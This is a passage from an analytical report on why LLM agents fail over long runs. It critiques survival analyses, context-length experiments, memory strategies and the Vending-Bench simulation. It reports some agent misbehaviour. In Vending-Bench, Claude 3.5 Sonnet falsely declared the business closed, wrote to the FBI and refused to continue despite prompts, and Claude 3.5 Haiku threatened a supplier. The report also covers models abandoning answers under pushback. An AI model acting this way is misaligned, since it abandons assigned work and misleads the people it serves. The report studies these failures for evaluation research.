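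However, the topic hardly changed, because every challenge concerned the original question. The challenges came from eight fixed templates, such as "Are you sure?", an insult and a claim to be an expert, so drift mostly measured which template followed which. The high hazard after an abrupt shift could mean that certain challenges, or certain changes of tone, are more persuasive than others.

The protective effect of accumulated drift is more doubtful. Li and colleagues checked it with an accelerated-failure-time model, in which covariates lengthen or shorten the time to failure instead of multiplying the hazard. Drift seemed to lengthen that time by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the model. They took this as evidence that the effect was not a statistical artefact.

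But this model's covariates are summaries of whole conversations rather than current values, and Li and colleagues do not specify whether the summaries stop at the failure. If they do, a conversation that fails in round 2 can include only one shift between challenges, while one that lasts eight rounds includes seven. Longer conversations would then have more accumulated drift even if drift had no effect on failure, just as long-surviving agents have larger final contexts. If the summaries cover all eight rounds, they include messages sent after the failure.

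The model's accuracy also suggests that its inputs included information about the outcome. Li and colleagues report Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of the predicted survival probabilities. For the log-normal version, the score fell from 0.265 in round 4 to 0.000 in round 8. A perfect score would be surprising if the model used only information available before each challenge, although the way the score treats censored conversations could also produce it.

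The Cox model does use current values, but frailty could explain its result. Suppose half of a model's answers are firm and half are shaky. A large shift makes the model abandon 60% of its shaky answers, a small shift makes it abandon 10%, and either shift makes it abandon 5% of its firm ones. The next challenge is the same in both cases and overturns 30% of the remaining shaky answers and 5% of the remaining firm ones. The hazard at that challenge is 12% after a large shift and 17% after a small one, because the large shift has already eliminated most of the shaky answers. The large shift therefore looks protective even though it made no answer firmer.

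Another result in the paper seems to conflict with the claim that drift is protective. Li and colleagues report that conversations in the top quarter for accumulated drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations lasted at least 7.8. This does not strictly contradict the Cox coefficient, which holds the latest shift and other covariates fixed. The groups may also be mislabelled. Their median survival times differ between statistical models, which suggests that Li and colleagues sorted conversations by predicted risk instead of by drift. But if the label is right, the conversations with the most drift failed sooner, and the claim needs much better evidence.

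Li and colleagues also used the accelerated-failure-time model as a warning system. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, and a false alert in 19% of those that did not. It could not work this well in real time if it relied on summaries of whole conversations. Eight short exchanges fill only a small part of a context window, so the study offers little evidence about agents that run for hundreds of steps.

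### How many failures a shape estimate needs

Estimating a single Weibull shape takes fewer failures than estimating a full regression, but a handful is still not enough. If every run ends in failure and the runs are independent, the standard error of ln k is approximately

SE(ln k) ≈ (√6/π) / √d ≈ 0.78 / √d

where d is the number of failures. An approximate 95% interval comes from dividing and multiplying the estimate by e^(1.96 × 0.78/√d). The table shows the intervals around an estimated k of 1.5, which would indicate a rising hazard.

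| Failures | Standard error of ln k | Divide and multiply k by | Interval around k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.98 | 0.76 to 2.97 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 1.41 | 1.07 to 2.11 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 1.24 | 1.21 to 1.86 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1.17 | 1.29 to 1.75 |

With five failures, the true shape parameter k could plausibly be as low as half or as high as twice the estimate, so the data are compatible with a falling, constant or steeply rising hazard. An 80% chance of detecting a mild rise (a true k of 1.2) would require about 140 failures.

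In a worked example in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in the Weibull Distribution*, Cohen (1965) estimated a shape of 0.506 from 20 failure times, with a variance of 0.007. The standard error is therefore about 17% of the estimate, as the formula predicts.

Cohen warns that bias can cause larger errors than random variation does. In small samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate of k tends to be too high, which would make agents seem to wear out. *Inferences On The Parameters Of The Weibull Distribution* (Thoman et al., 1969) provides exact intervals and a table of corrections for this bias. Censoring adds further uncertainty because the constant in the formula rises from 0.78 towards 1 when most runs end without failing. With five failures, this increases the factor from about 2 to 2.4.

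Adding more failures to the data doesn't help if they come from different agents. *Inference for the Weibull Distribution* (Scholz, 2015) describes an aircraft part that engineers redesigned after it began to fail early. Pooling the failures of the old and new versions can give a Weibull shape parameter below 1, as if the part became less likely to fail with age. Agent developers often change prompts, tools and models between batches of runs, so pooling the batches to get more failures could produce the same false result.

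## Experiments that change the context but keep the work the same

Experimenters can separate prompt length from how long the agent has been running, which is hard to do with regressions on ordinary logs. They can lengthen the prompt without adding steps by padding it with irrelevant text, or shorten it without removing steps by trimming the history. They can also give all the instructions in one message instead of over several steps. Most of these experiments change more than one thing at once, which weakens them.

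### Three formats for the same operations

The most direct comparison is Shubhra Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which analyses 10,664 runs by nine models. Six are open models with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters. The other three are GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all far behind the best models of late 2026.

Three of the four tasks consist of a stream of 2 to 32 operations. The agent has to keep several account balances, follow one variable through a series of assignments, or apply a series of edits to a short string. A program checks the final answer. Mittal presented the same problems in three formats:

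- **Natural:** one operation per turn, with the full history in the prompt.
- **Compressed:** the same operations over the same number of turns, but with only a carried-over state and the recent history in the prompt.
- **Padded:** all the operations in a single turn. Despite the name, this format repackages the operations and adds no filler.

Success was highest in the natural format at every length. Mittal measured the decline with length as a slope, the change in the log-odds of success each time the number of operations doubled. The last column of the table below shows what each slope would mean for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time with two operations.

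| Format | Slope per doubling | Odds of success multiplied by | Success with 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.44 | 0.64 | 61% |
| Compressed | −0.69 | 0.50 | 36% |
| Padded | −0.40 | 0.67 | 65% |

In the experiment, the padded format started from a lower success rate. Its slope did not differ significantly from the natural format's (p = 0.51), but the compressed format's slope did (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶). Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives failure, not the length of the context, and warns developers against truncating histories to save money.

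The compressed format can't support that conclusion, because it removed content as well as length. Mittal attributes the steeper fall to the agent losing the earlier reasoning it relied on. If that is right, the result shows that removing useful text hurts performance. Long prompts could also hurt performance, but by less than the lost information does. A test of length would have to make the prompt longer while keeping the number of operations fixed, and none of the three formats does this.

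The padded result is more informative, but it is evidence against run age as the cause. In that format the agent takes only one turn, whether the problem has 2 operations or 32, and success still fell about as fast. The number of calls to the model never changed, so the cause must be the amount of work or the length of the text that describes it.

Experiments can also vary the amount of work and the length of the text separately. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models up to 2,000 items, such as film reviews, in one prompt and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. They used only items that every model had classified correctly when given them one at a time. The success rate fell slightly up to about 100 items and was below 20% at 2,000. The number of items affected success more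 than the number of tokens did, even when the researchers made the text much longer.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. *ProgramDistill* (2026) sets tasks that require chains of dependent repairs. From depth 1 to depth 8, the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the median prompt grew from 47,500 tokens to 107,500. Most of that growth came by depth 4, but scores kept falling after that. Scores also fell with depth among runs with prompts of similar length. If depth is the number of repairs that must all succeed, a constant 83.4% chance of success on each repair predicts a score of 23.4% at depth 8, so the extra repairs would account for the whole decline without the agent getting worse.

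### The hidden chain

Mittal's fourth task is closer to real agent work. The agent follows a hidden chain of nodes to a target, using a tool to inspect each node and find the next one. Mittal did not vary the format in this task, so the evidence for the claim about steps and context comes only from the other three.

Even so, the study's best evidence of a rising hazard comes from this task. If the hazard per hop were constant, the success rate at 16 hops would be the square of the rate at 8.

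| Model | Success at 8 hops | Expected at 16 hops | Observed at 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

All the rates are multiples of a fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per cell. The DeepSeek shortfall could be chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the other two because they are so large. The hops are all alike, so there is no obvious reason to think the work gets harder later in the chain. But the run's age, the prompt length and the number of past mistakes all grow along the chain, and a limit on the number of turns could also cut off the longer runs. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit the pattern, since it succeeded more often at 16 hops (0.33) than at 4 (0.07).

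### Step accuracy and an impossible projection

Mittal bases the claim of a rising hazard on a different figure, the share of correct steps in long runs, which fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Like turn accuracy in the running-total task, this share includes knock-on errors, so it can fall even if the hazard of a first error is constant. Mittal notes that agents rarely recover. If they never recovered and all runs had the same constant hazard, 58% accuracy in the first third would imply about 5% in the last, far below the actual 44%. The actual figure probably stayed high because some models almost never fail on some of the tasks.

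First errors typically came about a third of the way through a run. A constant hazard of about 6.5% per step over 32 steps would put the average first error there, so a rising hazard isn't needed to explain this timing either.

The paper also claims that success follows a geometric curve, meaning that the chance of success is the same at each step. This curve fit best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the paper compared it only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, so it could easily have missed a gradual rise or fall in that chance.

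Mittal then projects success on longer tasks from the average reliability per step, 0.61. These projections can't come from the geometric law with that rate:

| Steps | Projected success | 0.61 to that power | Constant reliability that would give the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.897 |
| 30 | 0.30 | Less than one in a million | 0.961 |
| 100 | 0.24 | Effectively zero | 0.986 |

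One possible explanation is that Mittal made a separate projection for each model and task and then averaged them. Suppose that 40% of the combinations have a per-step reliability close to 1 and the rest have 0.35. The average reliability is 0.61, but average success at 8 steps is about 0.40, nearly all of it from the reliable combinations. Such an average would again reflect frailty, meaning differences between combinations, and would not describe the risk within any one run. The 0.24 figure is not a sound basis for planning a hundred-step task.

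### Longer prompts with nothing else to do

Other experiments have lengthened the prompt without adding work. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the facts and the question. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts word for word to check that it could still find them.

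With essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B recited the material perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy fell less, but still fell, when blank space replaced the essays. It also fell when the blank space came before the facts, which left the facts right next to the question.

The strictest version masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. The only difference from the short prompt was the distance between the facts and the question. Llama's accuracy still fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list, and from 57.3% to 7.3% at coding. Mistral 7B, the other small model, lost 7.9 to 34 points, depending on the task.

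This is strong evidence that length alone can hurt performance, but the effect was much smaller in larger models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on word problems, 3.1 on coding, 1 on general knowledge and none on addition. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on word problems and lost less than 4 on everything else. The results for Claude are hard to use because two of its four rows are identical, probably due to a misprint, and a third shows a sudden loss of 67.6 points.

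GPT-4o had already lost the full 7 points at 7,500 tokens of padding, the shortest length tested on it. An agent that behaved this way would become less reliable early in its run and then stay at that level. Each problem also takes only a single answer, so the results don't show how the losses would build up over hundreds of steps.

### Padding a tool-using agent

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added padding to an agent's prompt before its first action, so that the prompt was already as long as it would be late in a run. They used the easiest versions of the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools. These versions include step-by-step instructions.

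On harmless tasks, 200,000 random tokens had very different effects:

- **GPT-4.1-nano**, with a window of 1 million tokens, fell from a score of about 80% to 40%.
- **Grok 4 Fast**, with a window of 2 million, dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000.
- **DeepSeek-V3.1** lost about 10 points.

The first two models failed while most of their context windows were still empty. The experiment also rules out run age as the cause, because the padding was added before the agents took any steps. However, random tokens are unlike an agent's real history. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano did best with passages of fiction, worse with random tokens and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Refusals may have affected this ranking, since the model's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40% with random padding.

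Padding did more damage when it came after the task description than when it came before. Padding after the description is also more realistic, because the task description usually comes first in a run and the history accumulates after it.

Long prompts may impair some abilities but not others. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, 100 arithmetic problems with up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The model got the wrong number 5.5% of the time with no padding and 6.0% with the most padding. But the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%, or 51 replies, 47 of which had the right number. The instruction to include the line was at the top of the prompt, and the problem was at the bottom.

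An agent could fail in the same way if it did the work correctly but misformatted a tool call. In Mittal's study, 21% of runs contained a turn that the program could not parse, and longer tasks had more of these turns. Serval's inserted text similarly broke the counter but not the processing of the current record.

### Replacing the agent every five steps

In the same paper, Anchan and Sen tested the effect of lengthening the job without lengthening the prompt. The model kept a running balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions of about 400 tokens each. Some transactions cancelled or released an earlier one, up to 12 steps back, and identified it only by a code. In one version, a single agent carried the full history. In the other, a fresh agent took over every five transactions with a note from its predecessor that listed the balance, the open items and the last 12 transactions.

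Anchan and Sen scored each update by whether it changed the balance by the right amount. They excluded percentage fees, which come out wrong whenever the balance is already wrong. The table shows the share of ledgers with no error in a scored update or in a balance passed on in a note. It also shows the average hazard per scored update that this share implies.

| Transactions | Success, one agent | Success, fresh agents | Implied hazard, one agent | Implied hazard, fresh agents |
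|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 69% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 6% | 24% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0% | 11% | No successes | 2.4% |

The single agent's hazard rose with the length of the job, and its error rate on scored updates went from 2.1% when the prompt was under 2,000 tokens to 68% above 36,000. The fresh agents' hazard stayed between 2% and 3%. Some of the single agent's errors occurred because it wrote more reasoning as its prompt grew and sometimes hit the 512-token reply limit. Excluding those replies, its error rate above 36,000 tokens was still 60%.

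An analyst could easily mistake inherited errors for wear-out, as the excluded fees show. In the runs with fresh agents, the error rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, even though the prompts stayed short. When the previous balance was correct, the rate was about 5.5% both early on (5 of 91) and later (3 of 55).

A separate test compared runs at the same point in the job. After 12 transactions, the researchers continued each run for five more, once with the full history and once with a note in its place. The error rate was 5.2% with the full history, and 3.2%, 2.0% and 1.8% with notes averaging 137, 183 and 255 tokens, respectively. These differences are imprecise, but they suggest that a short prompt is better if the note is complete enough.

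This is the clearest evidence against Mittal's conclusion, because the risk no longer rose even though the steps continued. But the note was unusually good, because the researchers knew that no transaction referred back more than 12 steps and could specify exactly what to keep. A fresh agent also doesn't see its predecessors' mistakes, so the improvement could come from the shorter prompt, the absence of those mistakes, or both. The experiment covered only one small model on one task.

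### A scratchpad that made long tasks worse

Khanal and colleagues tested a different memory aid in their 23,392 runs of ten open models. They compared an agent that used an ordinary loop with one that could also save notes to a scratchpad, which the program inserted into the prompt at every turn.

On tasks that take a person more than 30 minutes, the scratchpad did not raise any model's average partial-credit score. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B's from 0.71 to 0.58. The other eight models' scores fell by between 0 and 0.08. Khanal and colleagues conclude that simple memory aids hurt performance on long tasks, because writing notes uses up steps and the notes take up space in the context.

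The agent kept its full history alongside the scratchpad, whereas a handoff note would have replaced that history, so the scratchpad mostly repeated information already in the prompt. The limits on each run may have made the results worse. The program stopped a run after a set number of steps (the paper gives both 50 and 70) or 120,000 input tokens. If that budget counted the history again each time the program sent it, an agent that added 1,000 tokens per step would use it up in about 15 steps, and a growing scratchpad would use it up sooner. The run would then fail because of the budget, even if the agent was still working well.

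The study also tried to measure when a run melts down, which it describes as a change from coherent work to looping, contradiction and invented results. The measure is the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i. The program marks a meltdown at the first step where H is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier.

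With this threshold, the program reports a meltdown when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls. Three tools give an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, which is too low, and four give 1.92. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs a test could therefore qualify while working normally. An agent that calls one tool over and over has an entropy of zero and never qualifies, although looping is one of the behaviours the measure is supposed to detect. A separate safeguard ended runs that repeated an identical call three times within six steps.

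This probably explains what Khanal and colleagues call a paradox. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 scored best on the longest tasks but also had the highest meltdown rates, at 19% and 13%. The researchers suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler possibility is that strong models use more of their tools. The researchers set the meltdown threshold using 1,590 runs on short tasks and have not yet checked it against runs that people labelled as meltdowns.

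The median onset for these two models was between steps 11 and 24, depending on the length of the task. These medians can't show whether the risk of onset rises as a run continues without the number of runs still going at each step. Even with that number, they would measure variety in tool use better than failure.

### When to summarize, and what to keep

Unlike a scratchpad, a summary replaces the history. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li and colleagues compared four ways of shortening a search agent's context. Three acted whenever the prompt filled 30% of the window. One summarized everything, one deleted everything, and one deleted all but the last three turns. In the fourth, the model regularly checked a short list of conditions and summarized only if, for example, it had just settled part of the question. The table gives average accuracy over three benchmarks.

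| Treatment of the history | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 36.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| Delete everything at 30% | 38.2% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Keep the last three turns at 30% | 41.2% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Summarize at 30% | 41.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Summarize when the conditions are met | 46.4% | 63.9% | 59.2% |

Even deleting all the accumulated context worked better than keeping it. But agents that kept everything had to stop when the context window was full, sometimes before giving an answer. Some of the gain therefore comes from having room to continue, and the accuracy figures don't show how much comes from better decisions at each step.

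The timing results are less open to this objection, since all the shortened versions had room to continue. Summarizing at chosen moments beat summarizing at 30% by at least about 4.5 points for every model. When GLM-4.7-Flash was free to summarize at any point, without the list of conditions, its accuracy dropped to 41.0%, about the same as with the fixed schedule. The list prohibited summarizing in the middle of a chain of reasoning, when a summary is most likely to lose something the next step needs.

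Li and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy in competition mathematics could improve if summaries were better timed. Skipping the scheduled summary whenever the current answer was correct would have raised a small model's accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. This rule requires the answer key, and the gain probably overstates the harm that summaries do. A model that reconsiders a problem will sometimes abandon a correct answer even with its full history, and the rule prevents those changes too.

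Developers can also shorten the context more selectively. A search agent in *LexiHorizon* (2026) kept all its own reasoning and actions but only its recent tool results in full. Its average number of tool calls rose from 29.5 to 54.9, while the 95th percentile of its context length fell from about 121,000 tokens to 28,000. Logs from both versions would therefore help researchers use regression to separate the effect of how long an agent has run from the effect of how full its context is.

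*CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien et al., 2026) removed only redundant or wrong text from the prompt. Coding agents often read the same file several times, and each old copy stays in the prompt after the file has changed. *CORVUS* instead kept one current copy of each file. Across four models and 573 tasks, final prompts were 15% to 32% shorter and some agents needed up to 37% fewer steps, but about as many runs succeeded as before. If length by itself were a major cause of failure on these tasks, shortening the prompts this much should have raised the success rate more clearly.

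### What each experiment removed and added

The results conflict less when the experiments are compared by what they did to the agent's information.

| Experiment | Removed | Added | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal, compressed format | Older history, including useful reasoning | A carried-over state | Fell faster with task length |
| Du and colleagues | Nothing | Essays, blank space or masked tokens | Large losses in small models, mostly small ones in large models |
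| Hadeliya and colleagues | Nothing | Up to 200,000 tokens of padding on harmless tasks | From a 10-point loss to complete failure |
| Khanal and colleagues | Nothing | The agent's own notes, at every turn | Unchanged or lower |
| Anchan and Sen, fresh agents | The full history, every five steps | A note designed for the task | Higher |
| Li and colleagues | Older history | A summary, in the better versions | Higher, partly because runs could continue |
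| Zheng and colleagues | Duplicate and outdated files | One current copy | About the same |

In these experiments, extra text helped only when it replaced something, except in Serval's, where a program reminded the agent of the correct count. Removing text helped when the agent kept what it needed or would otherwise have run out of room, and hurt when the agent lost useful reasoning. So a drop in success after truncation is not evidence that long contexts are safe. This applies both to Mittal's tasks and to a simulated vending business where researchers vary the size of the agent's memory.

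Run age has the least support of the three hypotheses. Success fell just as fast when Mittal's agents took a single turn, padding caused failures before the first step, and the hazard stayed roughly level through 100 transactions with fresh agents. Length and history are harder to separate, because a good note shortens the context and removes old mistakes at the same time. Anchan and Sen's method of continuing the same run in different ways could separate them if it included a version that started from the note and added neutral text until the prompt was as long as the original history. Length would be the cause if that version failed as often as the one with the full history, while something in the history would be the cause if it did as well as the note alone.

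## The vending-machine simulation and the claim that full context was not to blame

The experiments that altered an agent's context mostly used short tasks with exact answers. Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs released in February 2025, instead puts an agent in charge of a simulated business for up to 2,000 messages. Andon Labs found no clear correlation between when the agents broke down and when their memory filled up, and concluded that memory limits were not the cause. If that were right, it would count against both the context-length hypothesis and the idea that agents fail because they lose old history. But the published data rule out only a simple version of the context-length hypothesis.

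### A business with a fixed memory

The agent runs one vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the location. It has to find suppliers online, order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. A second agent does the physical jobs a person would do in a real business, such as restocking and collecting cash. Language models play the suppliers, and a simple formula determines sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. Axel Backlund, who founded Andon Labs with Lukas Petersson, says in their Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *Autonomous Organizations*, that any adult could do the job.

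If the agent replies without using a tool, the program sends a standard message telling it to continue its mission. A run lasts 2,000 messages unless the business runs out of money first. Andon Labs generally ran each model five times. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

At each call, Vending-Bench passes the agent at most the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. "Full memory" means that the history has reached this cap, not that it has filled the model's context window. The models' context windows held 100,000 to 2 million tokens, so a history at the cap took up 1.5% to 30% of the window. Andon Labs reports that a run uses more than 20 million tokens, but that total must count history again each time it is resent.

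The agent can also save notes outside the context, in a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts and a searchable database. Backlund says in the same interview that the agents mostly added notes to the scratchpad and hardly ever retrieved them. The agents' notes therefore probably did little to replace the history that the program dropped. A person who played the simulation used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

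### A delivery that had not arrived

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the human player, but its shortest run failed because of a problem with a delivery. The supplier's order confirmation gives an expected arrival date, and the agents often assumed the goods would be there that morning, although they could arrive later in the day. The agent would ask its assistant to restock the machine, and the assistant would report an error because the goods were not in the inventory. Waiting for the delivery email would have solved the problem.

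Claude instead treated the error as a system failure. It was searching for emergency contacts by message 190 and announced at message 245 that the business was closing. The simulation has no way to close the business, so the $2 daily fee continued. Claude mistook the fee for theft and wrote to the FBI's cybercrime division at message 359. When the program prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and it would do nothing more. It had not gone back to work when the run ended at message 1,076.

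The same kind of mistake had different consequences in other runs. After misreading a delivery, o3-mini began typing tool names as ordinary text instead of calling the tools, and could not use one for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, then spent the rest of the run threatening the supplier with legal action. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, and started selling again.

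These accounts offer some support for the history hypothesis. Once o3-mini had stopped calling tools, its prompt gradually filled with reminders and its own failed replies, which gave it a pattern to continue. Petersson suggests in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the repeated reminder may be one reason agents fail. But this could explain only why an agent stays stuck, because the misread delivery came first.

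### The comparison of two dates

Andon Labs tested whether long inputs explained the breakdowns by comparing the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its memory became full.

| Model | Days until sales stop | Days until memory is full | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
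| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

The correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped is 0.167. Andon Labs also argues that if longer inputs caused the decline, it should happen while the history is still growing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

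Next to the table, Andon Labs concludes only that growing input length cannot be the sole explanation for the breakdowns. In the abstract, it goes further and suggests that they do not stem from memory limits at all. The Decoder, a technology news site, went further still and reported that the problems occur regardless of context window size.

The weaker statement is about having too much text in the prompt. A memory limit would more naturally mean having too little, because the program has dropped something the agent needs. An agent could have either problem, and evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

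In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Backlund says that almost the main lesson from the original benchmark was that very full context windows crashed the models. He adds that AI companies were not yet training models for long contexts. This is an offhand recollection, made while agreeing with a host who had partly blamed the repeated fees and failed attempts to quit, but it is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

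### Recalculating the correlation

Andon Labs gives no margin of error for its correlation. The figures in this subsection are this report's recalculations from Andon Labs' table.

Fisher's transformation, the usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r, converts r into z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent points. With r = 0.167 and nine models, z is 0.169 and its 95% interval is 0.169 ± 1.96/√6, or −0.63 to 0.97. Converting these limits back gives an interval for the correlation of about −0.56 to 0.75. The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong negative correlation, no correlation or a strong positive one.

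The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.96. Removing a point just because it doesn't fit is bad practice, but this one is also doubtful because the model's mean and minimum results are identical. That suggests Andon Labs ran it only once, and a single run should carry less weight than an average of five.

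An alternative is to keep all nine models and correlate their ranks, which limits the influence of an extreme value. The rank correlation is 0.57, much higher than 0.167, though not statistically significant with nine models. The lack of a clear correlation is mostly due to one model.

### Why a high correlation would not settle it either

The 0.81 does not show that full memory causes breakdowns, because both columns count simulated days and models differ in how many messages they use per day. A model that uses few messages per day takes more days to fill its memory and also more days to reach whichever message it eventually fails at.

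Suppose three agents all fill their memory at message 300 and fail at messages 500, 700 and 600. Counted in messages, the differences in when they fail can't be explained by when their memory fills, which is the same for all three. But if they use 12, 6 and 4 messages per day, their memory fills on days 25, 50 and 75, and they fail on about days 42, 117 and 150. The correlation between the two sets of days is 0.98, entirely because the agents work at different paces.

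In practice, agents can differ widely in how many messages they use per simulated day. Petersson says in the Cognitive Revolution interview that Grok 4, which Andon Labs tested later, got through perhaps three times as many days in its best runs because it often chose to wait for the next day. The program limited the number of messages in each run, which Andon Labs had not told the agents, so an agent that used fewer messages per day would be cut off on a later day. Some runs were still making sales when they were cut off, so they are censored and their last day of sales does not mark a breakdown.

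Stalled agents create an error in the other direction. An agent that has stopped running the business may send only short replies or wait for the next day. This adds very little text per day, so its memory fills later than it otherwise would have. This could explain why Gemini 2.0 Pro took 111 days to fill its memory. If so, its early breakdown delayed the filling, which lowers the correlation even if long prompts make agents fail.

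The averages also hide how much individual runs varied. Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped selling after 15 days on average, but four of its five runs failed within a few days without selling anything, so the fifth must have lasted more than 60 days. We therefore can't tell from the six-day difference whether a typical run failed before or after its memory filled.

The same applies to the sample as a whole. A correlation between group averages, called an ecological correlation, can differ greatly from the correlation between individuals. Even comparing individual runs would not be enough, because wear-out means that failure becomes more likely as a run goes on, and nine averages contain no information about when in a run failures happen.

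The day sales stop is also a poor measure of when an agent failed. Sales can continue after a fatal mistake while the machine still has stock, and they can stop because the business has no money. When Andon Labs started GPT-4o mini with only $100, it sold much less, and a daily fee of $5 ended every run before day 100. Removing the fee did not help, because the agent tended to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day.

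A stopping date also does not show gradual decline. Backlund says Grok 4's net worth rose faster early in its runs and levelled off or fell later. That might be a form of wear-out, but a comparison based on breakdowns would not detect it, because Grok 4 was still profitable in all five runs.

### What late breakdowns rule out

Seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after their memory had filled. Andon Labs treats this as evidence against the context-length hypothesis because the damage should occur while the prompt is growing. But the prompt stays long after it stops growing, so any extra risk should level off at its highest point, not disappear.

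For example, suppose that prompt length is the only cause of failure, and that the daily hazard rises steadily from zero to 1% as the memory fills over 50 days, then stays at 1%. The cumulative hazard is 0.25 by day 50, so about 22% of runs fail before the memory is full and 78% fail afterwards. Those later failures happen, on average, 100 days after the memory filled. This version of the hypothesis therefore predicts a long gap between full memory and breakdown.

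The gap is evidence that context growth is not the sole cause. If an agent works normally for 51 days with a full memory and then breaks down, an increase in length did not trigger the breakdown. It is also unlikely that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fails as soon as its history passes some fixed length below 30,000 tokens. Something else, possibly only chance, must determine when these runs fail.

Andon Labs makes two further arguments that length is not the only cause. The first is that 30,000 tokens is far below what the models can accept. This argument is weak because models can get worse long before their context windows are full. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost accuracy on word problems with only 7,500 tokens of padding. The second argument is that agents also got worse in an experiment with a cap of 10,000 tokens. This shows that agents can break down without a 30,000-token prompt, but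 a shorter prompt might still make a breakdown less likely.

The timing also fits the opposite explanation, that agents fail because they lose information. The program starts dropping old history once memory is full, so an agent that keeps working for a while and then breaks down may have lost something it needed only later, such as the address of its first supplier. In that case, the abstract's claim about memory limits would be wrong, even though the low correlation was calculated correctly.

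However, losing old history doesn't easily explain the typical breakdown. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes 51 days to fill its memory and keeps working at the same pace, a full memory covers roughly the last 51 days. By day 102, the program would have dropped nearly everything from the first 51 days, but the prompt would still contain an order confirmation from the previous week, so an agent that misreads it is misunderstanding information it still has.

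Another possibility is that every delivery carries about the same risk. Suppose an agent receives one delivery a week and has a 5% chance of fatally misreading each one. About half the runs would survive 13 deliveries, so a typical run would break down after about three months, well after its memory had filled. The average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be consistent with this constant risk.

### Smaller memories did better

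Andon Labs also tested memory caps of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, though only with GPT-4o mini. The agents with larger memories performed worse. This is more direct evidence about context than the table of dates, because the experimenters chose the caps and the agents' progress could not affect them.

The result is the opposite of what we would expect if dropped history were the main problem. An agent with a 10,000-token cap loses its history sooner and keeps less of it, so it should do worst. Extra note-taking doesn't explain the result, because Andon Labs found no significant difference in how much the three groups used their memory tools. The experiment therefore supports the abstract's claim in the sense that a shortage of memory was not to blame. But it undermines any suggestion that the amount of context doesn't matter, including The Decoder's version of the claim.

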